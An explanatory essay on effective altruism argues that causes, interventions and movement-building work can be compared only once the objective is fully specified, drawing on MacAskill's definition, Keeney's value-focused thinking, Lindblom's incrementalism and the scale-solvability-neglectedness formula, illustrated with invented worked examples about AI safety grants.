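# Specifying the objective before comparing causes, interventions and movement-building work in effective altruism and AI safety

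## What cause prioritisation and movement building are

Effective altruism is a research project and social movement concerned with doing as much good as possible with limited money and time. The Standard's news explainer *Effective Altruism* (October 2026) gives the usual history. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also accept some sacrifice to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to found GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least a tenth of their income. The movement later took up farmed animals and global catastrophes. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own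 story* (2026) reports that the movement is still growing, despite the fraud of its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, and the hostility of the Trump administration.

People in effective altruism choose between very different kinds of work, such as distributing malaria nets, campaigning to help caged hens, researching AI and recruiting at universities. One option can be called better than another only relative to an objective, which is what the person deciding wants to achieve, stated fully enough to rank the options. Two people with different objectives can disagree about the ranking without either being wrong about the facts.

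### A definition in two parts

*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) is the nearest thing to an official account of the movement's aim. It defines effective altruism as an intellectual project combined with a practical one. The intellectual project uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, where "good" provisionally means wellbeing, counted impartially. The practical project acts on the findings. An economist who compares health programmes works on the intellectual project even if she donates nothing, and a donor who follows her advice works on the practical one.

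Effective altruism is a project, not a moral claim, so people can join without accepting a duty to give. MacAskill says this partly reflects what the movement's leaders wanted. In a 2015 survey, 80 per cent of them opposed including any requirement of sacrifice in the definition. Defining it as a project also lets people with quite different moral views take part, since most of them agree that there is at least some reason to help others.

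A person can do more good by giving more or by getting more out of what she already gives, but "most" in the definition refers only to the second. Someone who gives 1 per cent of her income and chooses extremely well where to give it is maximising in this sense.

MacAskill includes theoretical models and philosophical argument, as well as data, in "evidence and careful reasoning". Nobody can run a randomised trial to learn the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, and no experiment can show how to weigh a small benefit to many people against a large benefit to a few.

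Impartiality here means that two worlds containing the same finite set of individuals are equally good if the individuals in one can be matched one-to-one with individuals in the other who have the same level of wellbeing. Pummer and MacAskill (2019), in *Effective Altruism*, give an example with three people. An outcome where Anya has 1 unit of wellbeing, Basilio 10 and Chloe 100 is exactly as good as one where Chloe has 1, Anya 10 and Basilio 100. Names, nationalities and family ties make no difference. An impartial person can still give priority to whoever is worst off, provided she would do so whoever that person was.

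"Welfarist" means that only wellbeing counts as good in itself, so art and biodiversity matter only insofar as they make someone's life go better. This was the least popular part of the definition. In the 2015 survey, 52.5 per cent of the leaders wanted welfarism and impartiality included and 25 per cent did not. MacAskill keeps it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Allowing any view of the good would mean that a white supremacist could practise effective altruism, while allowing only one detailed theory would exclude most of the movement. The definition includes the word "tentatively" because wellbeing is a working assumption, which MacAskill would drop if people in the movement came to think that the best way to do good was something other than promoting wellbeing.

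### What the definition leaves undecided

Impartial welfarism leaves the objective partly unspecified, because an impartial welfarist still has to decide whose wellbeing to count, over what period, and in what unit.

One such question is whether a hen's suffering matters as much as a comparable amount of human suffering. MacAskill allows for different ways of weighting different creatures, but this fits awkwardly with his own formal condition. If hens count among the individuals, swapping a hen's level of wellbeing with a human's should leave the world exactly as good as before, so any discount for hens would have to be applied earlier, when measuring how much wellbeing a hen has. The question has reached national politics. AFP reports that the White House accused the movement in a memo of preferring to save "shrimp over families".

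The period is at least as contentious. The pairing test compares worlds with the same inhabitants, so we cannot use it to judge whether a world is better for having more happy people in it, and an action that affects the distant future nearly always changes who will be born. GiveWell, in *Effective altruism* (2013), noted that groups in the movement already disagreed about whether to study questions such as how the value of enabling a birth compares with that of averting a death. GiveWell thought that such questions, however important, often yield little to further investigation, and it preferred to spend its researchers' time elsewhere. That is a defensible way to run a research team, but any ranking that includes both distributing bednets and preventing human extinction still has to assume an answer.

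One analyst may count lives saved, another years of healthy life, and another units of wellbeing, and their totals can favour different options. Pummer and MacAskill give a case where simple addition leads to a conclusion many people reject. If preventing a mild headache is worth 0.01 units and preventing a death is worth 1,000, then sparing 200,001 people a headache (2,000.01 units) beats saving two lives (2,000 units). Yet nearly everyone accepts some adding up, for example that saving enough people from losing their legs could outweigh saving two from death.

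MacAskill deliberately left these questions open, and he and Pummer treat answering them as part of the project. The drawback is that two people can both practise effective altruism correctly and still want different things.

### Causes, interventions and the work of comparing them

A cause is a broad problem on which people can spend resources, such as malaria, factory farming or the risks from advanced AI. An intervention is a specific action or programme within a cause, such as handing out insecticide-treated bednets to prevent malaria. Most large organisations in the movement sort causes into three groups: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks.

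These boundaries are looser than they look. The forum post *Why cause area as the unit of analysis* describes two people who agree about every project in a cause but still argue about the cause, because its supporter points to the best projects and its opponent points to the worst. One reader replied that comparing causes can only mean comparing the best intervention in each. Another objected that nobody knows what the best intervention is, and that a student choosing a field to train in needs to know whether it has several good options.

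Cause prioritisation is the comparison of causes to decide where additional resources will do the most good. A foundation is prioritising causes when it asks whether its next million dollars should go to malaria or to pandemic preparedness, but not when it compares bednets with malaria vaccines, because by then it has already chosen malaria. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by Coefficient Giving (a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy), argues that the choice of cause is the most important decision a philanthropist makes, and that most philanthropists base it on familiarity or an emotional connection. Coefficient Giving rates causes on their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and describes these criteria as stand-ins for an ultimate goal of impact.

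Little of the movement's research is of this kind. Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team (2025), in *Or on the types of prioritization, their strengths, pitfalls, and how EA should balance them*, estimated how staff at ten organisations divided their prioritisation work. About 89 per cent of it compared interventions within a single cause, 9 per cent compared causes, and 2 per cent compared interventions across causes. A reader pointed out in the thread *Doing prioritization better* that the split depends on how narrowly causes are defined. If farmed animals and wild animals were separate causes, more of the work would count as cause prioritisation. The team reasonably answered that a researcher who only compares animal programmes with each other still never asks whether the money should go to nuclear security.

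Donors do face the wider question. In May, Rethink Priorities offered to answer it for them with a fund that pools donations and divides them among all three families of causes (*Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, 2026).

Movement building is work that adds people, money, skill or good reasoning to a movement or a research field. Examples include a three-month fellowship that trains newcomers in AI governance and a student group that runs a weekly reading course. The Centre for Effective Altruism made growing the community the centrepiece of its 2025 and 2026 strategy, and reports that engagement with its programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent in the first year, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent. Any good that movement building does comes later and indirectly, through what the recruits go on to do, though some people class it as a cause. People in the movement dispute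 how much growth is desirable.

The relevant quantity for all of these activities is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. If a charity hands out bed nets in a district where the health ministry was about to hand out the same nets, the children would have had nets anyway. The charity's impact in that district is therefore close to zero, apart from whatever the ministry does with the money it saved. The same applies when a student group takes credit for a member who would have become a safety researcher anyway.

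### AI safety as a cause

AI safety work aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some of it is technical, such as finding ways to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend, or testing whether a new model can do something dangerous. Other work concerns laws, standards and agreements between companies or states. According to The Standard, AI safety entered effective altruism by two routes. One was through philosophers in the movement, who developed longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously. The other route was through the neighbouring online community of rationalists, which had grown up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

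The movement's funding and opinion shifted towards AI over about a decade. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, the movement's largest funders, put $30 million into OpenAI's non-profit through their foundation in 2017, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. That year the Open Philanthropy Project, which advised them, spent 15 per cent of its grants on AI risk and 42 per cent on global health, MacAskill reports, and in a survey of the movement 16 per cent named AI as a top priority and 41 per cent named extreme poverty. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42 per cent of respondents had changed cause since joining, most of them away from global poverty. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that AI risk drew level with global health in the 2024 survey, with 35 per cent calling AI a top priority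 and 30 per cent global health and poverty. Respondents choose whether to take these surveys, so the percentages are rough. Global health has still received the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving.

### One donor, three advisers

A donor has $100,000 and three proposals for spending it. Her advisers, Ruth, Omar and Lena, agree on what each would achieve (the figures are invented). A bednet charity would prevent 20 deaths. A team of AI safety researchers would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a billion. A student group would pay an organiser to recruit ten students who would not otherwise have joined. Over their careers, those ten would fund enough bednets to prevent 12 deaths and do enough safety research to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one in two billion. The grants would have no other effects.

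Ruth wants to prevent as many deaths as possible and sees no gain in causing additional births. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance that everyone dies prevents 8 deaths in expectation. The student group comes to 12 plus 4. She recommends bednets.

Omar counts a future life made possible as equal to a life saved. Pummer and MacAskill mention that Earth could host around ten million billion people over the next billion years, and one billionth of that is ten million. Omar therefore judges the research to be better by a wide margin and recommends it.

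Lena wants the movement to have more capable people in it. She recommends the student group.

| What the adviser counts | Bednets | AI safety research | Student group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: expected deaths prevented | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Omar: expected lives saved or made possible | 20 | about 10 million | about 5 million |
| Lena: people added to the movement | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The three advisers already agree about malaria and AI, so further research on either would not settle their disagreement. MacAskill's definition would not settle it either, because Ruth and Omar are both impartial, both care about wellbeing, and differ on a point of population ethics that he deliberately left open. In his guide for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) handles this difficulty by attaching a condition to his strongest recommendations: "if your goals and model of the world align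 with theirs". Since the three advisers share a model of the world, the donor can only choose between them by their goals.

People can fund AI safety without thinking like Omar. Had the research lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in a hundred million, Ruth would have counted 80 deaths prevented and joined him. One reader of the 2024 survey made a similar point, that people who expect dangerous AI within ten years can worry about it without being concerned for distant generations. Still, Pedersen and Moss found that respondents who put the long-term future first tended to rate AI risk higher and global health lower, so differences like the one between Ruth and Omar probably contribute to real disagreements.

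Lena is in a weaker position than Ruth or Omar because somebody will ask what her ten recruits are for. On the agreed figures, bednets would prevent more deaths than the recruits, and the research would do more to protect the future. With other figures, a student group could easily do better by Ruth's measure or Omar's, since ten careers can achieve a great deal. But the argument for the group would then rest on Ruth's objective or Omar's, and the recruits would count only as a means to that objective.

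## What a complete objective contains and how to write one down

The donor in the last example had three proposals on her desk before anyone asked what she wanted from them. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst at Duke University, thinks that most people decide in this order and that it is backwards. In his method, value-focused thinking, you work out what a decision should achieve before looking for options. Lena could use it to explain what her ten recruits are for.

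### Objectives before alternatives

In his 1994 MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney uses the term alternative-focused thinking for the usual habit of listing the options that come to mind and only then looking for criteria to choose between them. He recommends starting with values, meaning everything the decision-maker cares about in that decision, because options matter only as ways of achieving those values. People who start with options can also overlook much of what matters. For example, those who draft air pollution standards have usually compared them by the parts per million of each pollutant. If they asked the people affected, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

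In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, Keeney applies the method to a pipeline. He first rewrites each value as a verb and an object, so "water quality" becomes "avoid pollution of the aquifer". He then separates fundamental objectives, which the decision maker wants for their own sake within the decision at hand, from means objectives, which she wants only because they help achieve other objectives. For example, following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents and so to less loss of life.

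To separate means objectives from fundamental ones, the analyst asks the person why each objective is important. If the answer names another objective, the original is a means, and the analyst asks the same question about the new one. She stops when the person can only reply that the objective matters in itself, which makes it fundamental. The answers can differ from person to person. Learning is a means objective for a student who wants it to raise her salary, and a fundamental objective for one who simply likes knowing things.

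Asking "why" repeatedly nearly always leads to something like a good life or a better world, which is too broad to help anyone choose a pipeline route. Keeney therefore ties the objective to the decision context, meaning the set of options the decision maker actually has. His 1992 book, which the forum post *Value-Focused Thinking* summarises chapter by chapter, uses carbon monoxide as an example. The US Environmental Protection Agency could aim to reduce emissions of the gas, its concentration in the air, people's exposure to it, or the illness it causes. Each aim is a means to the next, broader one. Broader aims give the agency more options, since it can reduce illness in ways that leave emissions unchanged.

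Keeney's two main tests for where to stop are whether the objective is essential and whether it is controllable. An objective is essential if the options would affect it in ways that matter, and controllable if the options include every way the decision maker could affect it. Someone deciding what to have for dinner cares about her quality of life, but it isn't controllable in this sense because most of what she could do about it has nothing to do with dinner. A better objective would be to eat something healthy that the children will finish.

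### Why a means and its end should not both score points

Keeney warns against scoring options on means objectives and fundamental objectives together, because the same benefit then counts twice. Suppose a funder gives each proposal up to ten points for researchers trained and up to ten for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and adds the two scores. A training programme gets 8 for researchers and 5 for risk. A project to draft a safety standard trains nobody, so it gets 0 for researchers and 7 for risk. The training programme wins by 13 to 7, although the funder wants trained researchers only because they reduce risk, and the standard would reduce it more. The programme's 5 points for risk already include everything the researchers would achieve, so adding the 8 points counts that benefit twice.

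The correction is to leave the researchers out of the total and use their number and quality to forecast how much risk the programme will reduce. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) points out that a means objective should stay out of the final score but is still useful for other purposes, such as thinking up new options.

If the funder also valued the training for its own sake, say because she wanted to give fifty people more interesting careers, it would be a second fundamental objective, and counting it separately would not be double counting. She would have to decide how much weight to give it relative to reducing risk. People sometimes have such motives and leave them unstated.

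Keeney's book also gives a way to detect the mistake. Roughly, adding up scores makes sense only if the value of doing well on one criterion does not depend on the result on another. When it does depend, somebody has usually treated a means as an end or left out an objective. The funder could ask how much she would pay for fifty trained researchers who went on to reduce no risk. If she would pay nothing, "researchers trained" does not belong in the sum.

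### The parts of a full specification

"Reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" has a verb and an object, and for many people it is close to a fundamental objective. But it leaves several things unspecified, so we cannot use it to rank many pairs of projects.

An objective needs to specify its beneficiaries, the individuals whose gains and losses count. They might be everyone alive, the citizens of one country, animals as well as people, or people who will exist only if things go well.

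A complete objective also needs a unit of benefit, and choosing that unit settles a moral question. Keeney's example is minimising loss of life. An analyst who counts deaths treats the death of a ten-year-old and that of an eighty-year-old as equally bad. If she instead counts expected years of life lost, the figures are 66 and 6, so preventing the child's death is worth eleven times as much.

The time horizon is the period over which benefits count. An analyst who stops at 2060 gives no weight to a death in 2061. If she stops there only because the 2060s are hard to predict, she should keep later deaths in the objective and be less confident in her forecasts about them.

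Aggregation is how benefits to different individuals combine into one ranking. Most analysts add them up, but one could give extra weight to the worst off. An analyst with more than one fundamental objective also needs a rate of exchange between them. Keeney thinks this rate has to compare specific amounts, for example by valuing the prevention of one casualty at five million dollars. In Keeney's view, calling safety five times as important as cost is meaningless because it doesn't specify how much safety or how much cost.

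Her attitude to risk matters when she is unsure what an option will do. Suppose one grant would certainly prevent 10 deaths and another has a 1 per cent chance of preventing 1,100. The second prevents 11 deaths in expectation (the probability multiplied by the number), so someone who goes by expected totals prefers it, but many people would choose the certain 10.

The baseline is what the grantmaker compares each option with. What would have happened without a grant depends on where the money would have gone instead. The same grant can look excellent compared with leaving the money in the bank but poor compared with funding the best other proposal.

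Constraints are things she will not do however much good they would achieve, such as deceiving applicants or breaking the law. If she would deceive an applicant for a large enough gain, honesty is a heavily weighted objective rather than a constraint, and she should write it down that way.

Finally, she has to state whose resources she is allocating. A foundation deciding how to spend its own million dollars may treat a volunteer's year of work as free. Someone allocating the resources of the whole movement would consider what else the volunteer could have done that year.

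### From "train 50 AI safety researchers" to a complete statement

Suppose Lena now works for a foundation with $1 million to spend on AI safety in 2027, and her plan gives the objective as "train 50 AI safety researchers". A colleague asks why that is important. Lena replies that the field has too few people to run the experiments it needs. The experiments matter because AI companies could use the results to find dangerous behaviour in their systems before releasing them. That matters because undetected behaviour might cause a disaster, and a disaster matters because people would die. When the colleague asks why that is important, Lena has no further reason to give.

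Each of her answers is also a factual claim that could be false. If the companies ignored the experiments, fifty more researchers would prevent no deaths by that route. Her objective no longer includes the number fifty, since none of her answers depends on it. Once she aims to prevent deaths, she can consider options that the original wording excluded, such as buying computing time for researchers who already have jobs.

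Omar would have carried on for one more step, to the future lives that a disaster could prevent. Lena considers this and decides that she is not trying to bring more people into existence. She stops counting at 2060 because she expects later funders to be able to deal with later disasters. She decides to go by expected totals, though with some hesitation. After an afternoon's work she has this:

> Spend the foundation's $1 million AI safety budget for 2027 to prevent as many deaths as possible from AI-caused disasters before 2060. Count every human death equally, whatever the person's age or country, and count nothing for people who are never born. Judge each grant by the expected total number of deaths it would prevent, compared with leaving the money unspent. Do not mislead applicants or fund work that would mainly make AI systems more capable.

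Lena's statement is much clumsier than "train 50 AI safety researchers", but people can object to her choices only because she has written them down. Omar will object to the clause about people who are never born. Someone else may notice that if a trainee leaves a malaria charity to join the programme, the resulting malaria deaths do not count, because the objective covers only AI-caused disasters. That restriction suits a budget set aside for AI safety but would be a serious omission in a plan for the whole movement.

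### Would two strangers rank the projects alike?

One way to check the statement is to give it to two people who have never met Lena, along with two proposals and one set of forecasts, and ask each person to rank the proposals. Without shared forecasts, they might disagree about the facts, which no objective can settle.

Two invented proposals cost $1 million each. An evening course would train 50 people, of whom 40 would have entered the field anyway. The work of the other 10 would lower the chance of a disaster that kills one million people by 1 in 50,000. An apprenticeship would train 12 people, none of whom would otherwise have entered the field. Their work would lower the chance that AI kills everyone, assumed to be 8 billion people, by 1 in 200 million. Either disaster would happen before 2060, if at all.

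| What the reader takes the objective to be | Evening course | Apprenticeship | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train as many researchers as possible | 50 | 12 | Course |
| Add researchers who would not otherwise have joined | 10 | 12 | Apprenticeship |
| Have the best chance of preventing any deaths | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200 million | Course |
| Prevent the most deaths in expectation | 20 | 40 | Apprenticeship |

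If the strangers have only "train 50 AI safety researchers", one may count graduates and choose the course, while the other may assume Lena meant additional researchers and choose the apprenticeship. "Reduce the number of deaths from AI" would not help much, because a stranger who dislikes long odds would still prefer the course. With the full statement, both should arrive at the same figures, 40 against 20.

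One pair of proposals is a weak test because two readers can agree by luck. Lena would learn more from pairs that differ on a point she found hard, such as a project that mainly protects the elderly and one that mainly protects children. A statement can also pass every such test and still be the wrong objective. Strangers would agree perfectly when applying "Maximise the number of people who finish the course by December", but it is only a proxy measure, an easily observed quantity standing in for what she cares about.

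### How well people can list what they want

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people already know what they want without the effort described above. In Study 1 they asked 84 MBA students to imagine that they had not yet chosen a business school and to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing one. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them, marked which of these matched something they had already written, and then ranked their top ten. Sixty-two students completed the forms correctly.

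These students had all recently made this decision in real life. On average they had come up with 6.0 of the relevant objectives on the list themselves and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw them. Ten per cent had missed the objective they went on to rank first, and 71 per cent had missed at least one of their top five.

The researchers ran two more versions to address obvious doubts. In Study 2, executive MBA students used a list of 31 objectives and ranked their top ten about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The result was slightly worse, with 35 per cent missing their most important objective. Study 3 used a decision the students were still making, the choice of a summer internship. They had a week to think, got a reminder halfway through and were encouraged to consult other people, but they still missed about half of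 their objectives.

| Study | Decision | Usable participants | Relevant objectives produced unaided | Recognised only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business school, already chosen | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | Business school, already chosen | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | Summer internship, not yet chosen | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The importance ratings in Study 3 are some evidence that students weren't ticking objectives on the list just because ticking is easy and most of the items sound worthwhile. On a nine-point scale, they gave 7.4 to the objectives they had produced themselves, 6.8 to those they had only recognised, and 2.9 to a bogus objective that the researchers had slipped in, so they did not approve of everything they saw. The students were also generous in matching their own objectives to those on the list. One decided that "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers"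 was the same as meeting senior managers. Bond and colleagues therefore think that their figures overstate how complete the students' own lists were.

Their company case is closer to a foundation's situation. In the 1990s the disc-drive manufacturer Seagate bought about a dozen software firms and had to combine them into a single business. Keeney interviewed 12 of its executives for about an hour each, asked them about customers, shareholders and society, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half. The managers then agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted. This agreement is weaker evidence of forgetting than the students' ticks, because a manager can accept a colleague's objective for the company without having forgotten it himself. Keeney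 was also testing a method he had invented.

The same three researchers tested remedies in their 2010 paper. They first gave 94 students a similar exercise about buying a poster and asked why they had missed so many objectives. About half of those who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. The experiments that followed tried to correct both faults.

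In one study, 20 doctoral students listed their objectives for a dissertation topic, then tried again with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". They added an average of 4.5 objectives to their original 7.25, though some of that gain came from trying again. The researchers also compared three groups of MBA students, with 158 usable participants in all. The group that got similar headings at the outset wrote longer lists than the group that got no help, but missed just as many objectives (7.9 in both groups). A third group, which began with four sample objectives, missed 10.8. Examples seem to fix people's attention on similar objectives, so a funder who opens a planning meeting by reading out a few examples may do more harm than good.

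In the largest experiment, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship and were then asked to look again, in one of six ways. Those who simply reviewed their lists added 0.55 objectives on average. Those who were first told that people usually miss half of their important objectives added 2.77. When the researchers also asked for at least three, six or nine more, students added 3.08, 3.90 and 4.87. Some students may have been padding their lists to reach the number, but they rated the additions about as highly as their original objectives (7.23 against 7.28). Keeney therefore advises people to write a list alone, assume it is incomplete, and try to double it. In a group, each member should do this before any discussion, because people who hear each other's suggestions tend to stay close to them.

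León's *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking* (1999) tested whether it helps to think about objectives before options, which none of these experiments did. Working on the same decision problem, one group began with objectives and another with possible solutions. León collected fourteen independent assessments of the structure of objectives in each group. Bond and colleagues cite the result as evidence that starting from objectives gives a more inclusive picture of the decision. Selart and Johansen report in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management* that the group that began with objectives also proposed more solutions, and more varied ones.

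Selart and Johansen's own experiment was less favourable. They asked 65 employees in the personnel department of a Swedish organisation for ways to save 20,000 crowns, and gave half of them a set of objectives to start from. The employees given objectives produced about 12 ideas each, and the others about 17. Raters who did not know which group an idea came from scored the first group's ideas as more innovative, at 4.38 out of five against 3.42. But Selart and Johansen's examples of these ideas include "increase planning" and "increase leadership quality", and it is hard to see how either would save 20,000 crowns. Unlike León's participants, the employees did not choose the objectives themselves, so the experiment only partly tested Keeney's method.

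Applying this to philanthropy takes some caution. A student choosing an internship is the authority on what she wants from it, so if she ticks "is enjoyable to do", enjoyment matters to her. A donor is choosing on behalf of other people or animals, so if she ticks "reduce the suffering of farmed fish", she has shown only that the idea appeals to her. Reminding her of that objective doesn't settle whether fish should count, or how much.

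The master lists also mixed means with ends. A student who forgot "helps me make good networking contacts" but remembered that she wanted a good job might have ranked the internships in the same order. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that missing objectives lead to worse decisions. The experiments also never asked anyone to settle a time horizon, a unit or an attitude to risk, the parts Lena found difficult. A foundation can reasonably conclude from them that one person's first list is probably incomplete and that several people writing separately will catch more.

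### Learning what one wants from the options

The political scientist Charles Lindblom raised a more basic objection in *The Science of 'Muddling' Through* (1959), which imagines an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable business profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each is worth how much of the others. He would then compare every possible policy, from strict central control to the abolition of all controls, and choose the one that scored highest. Or he could aim to keep prices level, allow for one or two other goals such as full employment, and leave most other values aside, without trying to rank even the few he was considering.

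Lindblom thought that competent administrators work in the simpler way and are right to. In his account, choosing goals and analyzing policies are "closely intertwined", as the University of Utah's summary, *Muddling Through*, puts it, whereas the textbook method puts the goals first. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* adds that he believed people can define their values only in a concrete situation, and that they can often agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose.

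Lena's hesitation about risk illustrates what he meant. If a colleague asks her in the abstract how she weighs certainty against expected deaths prevented, she may have no real answer. When she has to choose between a 1 in 50,000 chance of saving a million people and a 1 in 200 million chance of saving everyone, she may find that she has a strong preference. She may have formed it by looking at the two proposals, so it would be a mistake to say that she held it all along and had failed to write it down.

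The experiments give Lindblom some support, since even people with a week to think, or an expert interviewer to prompt them, did not produce a complete list. Bendor judges in *Incrementalism* that Lindblom's criticism of the comprehensive method has held up. But Lindblom was criticizing the attempt to rank every value in advance, and the administrator who aims to keep prices level does have an objective. Lindblom also preferred cautious trial and error on manageable short-term problems. A foundation can learn that way from a disappointing fellowship. People who work to prevent human extinction have to do more of their thinking beforehand, because nobody could learn from it afterward.

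Keeney is less rigid than his slogan of "values first" suggests. He accepts that it is useful to alternate between stating values and creating options, and one of his own techniques is to take an option, real or imaginary, and ask what is good or bad about it. He and Lindblom therefore disagree only slightly, mainly about whether to try to state objectives before looking at the options. Lena has a practical reason to try. If she has written nothing down and a friend runs the evening course, she could decide that she dislikes long odds because that favours the course. With a first draft written, she can still change her mind about risk, but she will have to cross out a sentence, give a reason that would apply to any project, and rank all the other proposals again by the new rule.

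## How the objective enters a comparison of causes

Lena's foundation had already set aside its million dollars for AI safety. A donor who is still choosing between AI safety and malaria faces a harder comparison, since she cannot examine every project in either field. People in effective altruism often compare causes with a formula that breaks the value of an extra dollar into three factors. One of these factors depends on what the donor counts as good, and she can easily change her definition of good partway through the comparison without noticing.

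### The three-factor formula

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a precise version. 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers that do good, wants to know how much an extra dollar or year of work on a problem would achieve. Because that is hard to estimate directly, it multiplies three things that may be easier:

> good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra dollar)

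The factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Suppose a disease will kill 2 million people and the world spends $100 million fighting it. Scale is the number of lives saved by solving 1 per cent of the problem, which is 20,000. Solvability is the share of the problem solved by spending 1 per cent more, which we can assume is 0.01 per cent. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra $1 million increases spending, which is 1 per cent. Multiplying 20,000 by 0.01 and by 1 gives 200 lives for $1 million. The units for the share solved and the increase in spending cancel, which leaves lives per dollar.

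The formula is true by definition, and the forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes that we can't learn from it alone how useful more work would be. That information comes entirely from the estimates we put into it. Analysts include neglectedness because people usually take the best opportunities first, so the same dollar achieves less in a crowded field.

80,000 Hours usually scores the factors on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. Its table for scale gives ten points both for lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 per cent and for saving 10 million years of healthy life each year. Giving these outcomes the same score means choosing an exchange rate between survival and health. 80,000 Hours accepts that such rates depend heavily on value judgements. Its own judgements are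 longtermist, and it tells readers with other values to define scale differently.

Defining it differently can change the scores a lot. Someone who counts a trillion future people counts 125 times as many lives at stake in human extinction as someone who counts only the 8 billion people now alive. On this scale, that adds about 4.2 points to any work that prevents extinction. 80,000 Hours treats a 4-point gap as grounds for reasonable confidence that one problem is better to work on than another. Ruth's and Omar's scores would differ by even more, although they agreed on every fact, because Omar counted far more than a trillion people.

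### One project and two ways of counting

Call the disease project Y. For the same $1 million, project X would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million. Assume the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and the world spends $1 billion trying to reduce it. All these figures are invented.

| | Project Y | Project X, counting 8 billion living people | Project X, counting a trillion future people |
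|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving 1 per cent of the problem | 20,000 | 8 million | 1 billion |
| Percentage of the problem solved by 1 per cent more resources | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Percentage increase in resources from $1 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected lives saved by $1 million | 200 | 80 | 10,000 |

X loses to Y if the donor counts only people now alive, and beats it by fifty to one if she counts a trillion future people. The two versions of X differ only in the top row. She doesn't need to know the exact future population, because X beats Y if she counts more than 20 billion people. That is two and a half times the number alive today, so she might prefer X even if she looked just a few generations ahead.

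### How the meaning shifts

Suppose the director of project X tells the donor that the project will save 10,000 lives. She objects that she doesn't feel obliged to bring future people into existence. He replies that extinction would also kill everyone alive today, including her and her children. That is true, but if she counts only people alive today, the figure is 80 lives, and she should choose Y. The director included future people to reach 10,000 but appealed only to present people when he defended the number, so he used two different meanings of "good".

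The meaning of "problem" can change too. Lizka Vaintrob's *ITN 201* (the letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, other names for the same factors) gives the example of improving how institutions make decisions. An analyst might judge importance by how much better the world would be if major institutions were saner, but neglectedness by the number of people who say they work on "improving institutional decision-making". Suppose those people spend $10 million a year, while governments and companies spend $10 billion on auditing, training and research that also make institutions saner. An extra $1 million is 10 per cent of the smaller sum but 0.01 per cent of the larger one. Combining the importance of the broad problem with the neglectedness of the narrow one could therefore make the work look a thousand times better than it is.

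80,000 Hours also prefers to count only deliberate work on a problem, but it corrects for the omitted work when it estimates solvability. If most progress comes from outside a small specialist field, doubling that field will solve only a little of the problem. This way of counting is consistent as long as the analyst makes that correction.

People who score causes informally often forget solvability because they assume it differs between problems by a factor of a hundred at most. One reason for this assumption is that few problems seem even ten times harder than normal. If each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem, one that hard would need ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the resources, to get as far as a normal problem gets with one doubling.

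Vaintrob shows how to exploit the assumption with what she calls the "cause-stuffing pump". An analyst starts with a plan to vaccinate 100 people, then redefines the problem to include another 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone, whom hardly anyone is trying to reach. Importance rises a thousandfold and neglectedness barely changes. Solvability should fall a thousandfold, since the money will still vaccinate the same 100 people, but if the analyst follows the rule of thumb, it falls by a factor of 100 at most. The same plan then looks at least ten times better.

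She thinks this also happens by accident. For example, people who work on preparing for an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress, may include the ideal allocation of resources in space among their goals. That makes the problem enormous, but they may have no plan for that part. 80,000 Hours warns of the opposite trick, defining a problem narrowly, since combating malaria will look more pressing than global health just because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. An analyst who wants a particular answer can therefore try to get it by widening or narrowing the definition.

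### Can anyone rank causes before interventions?

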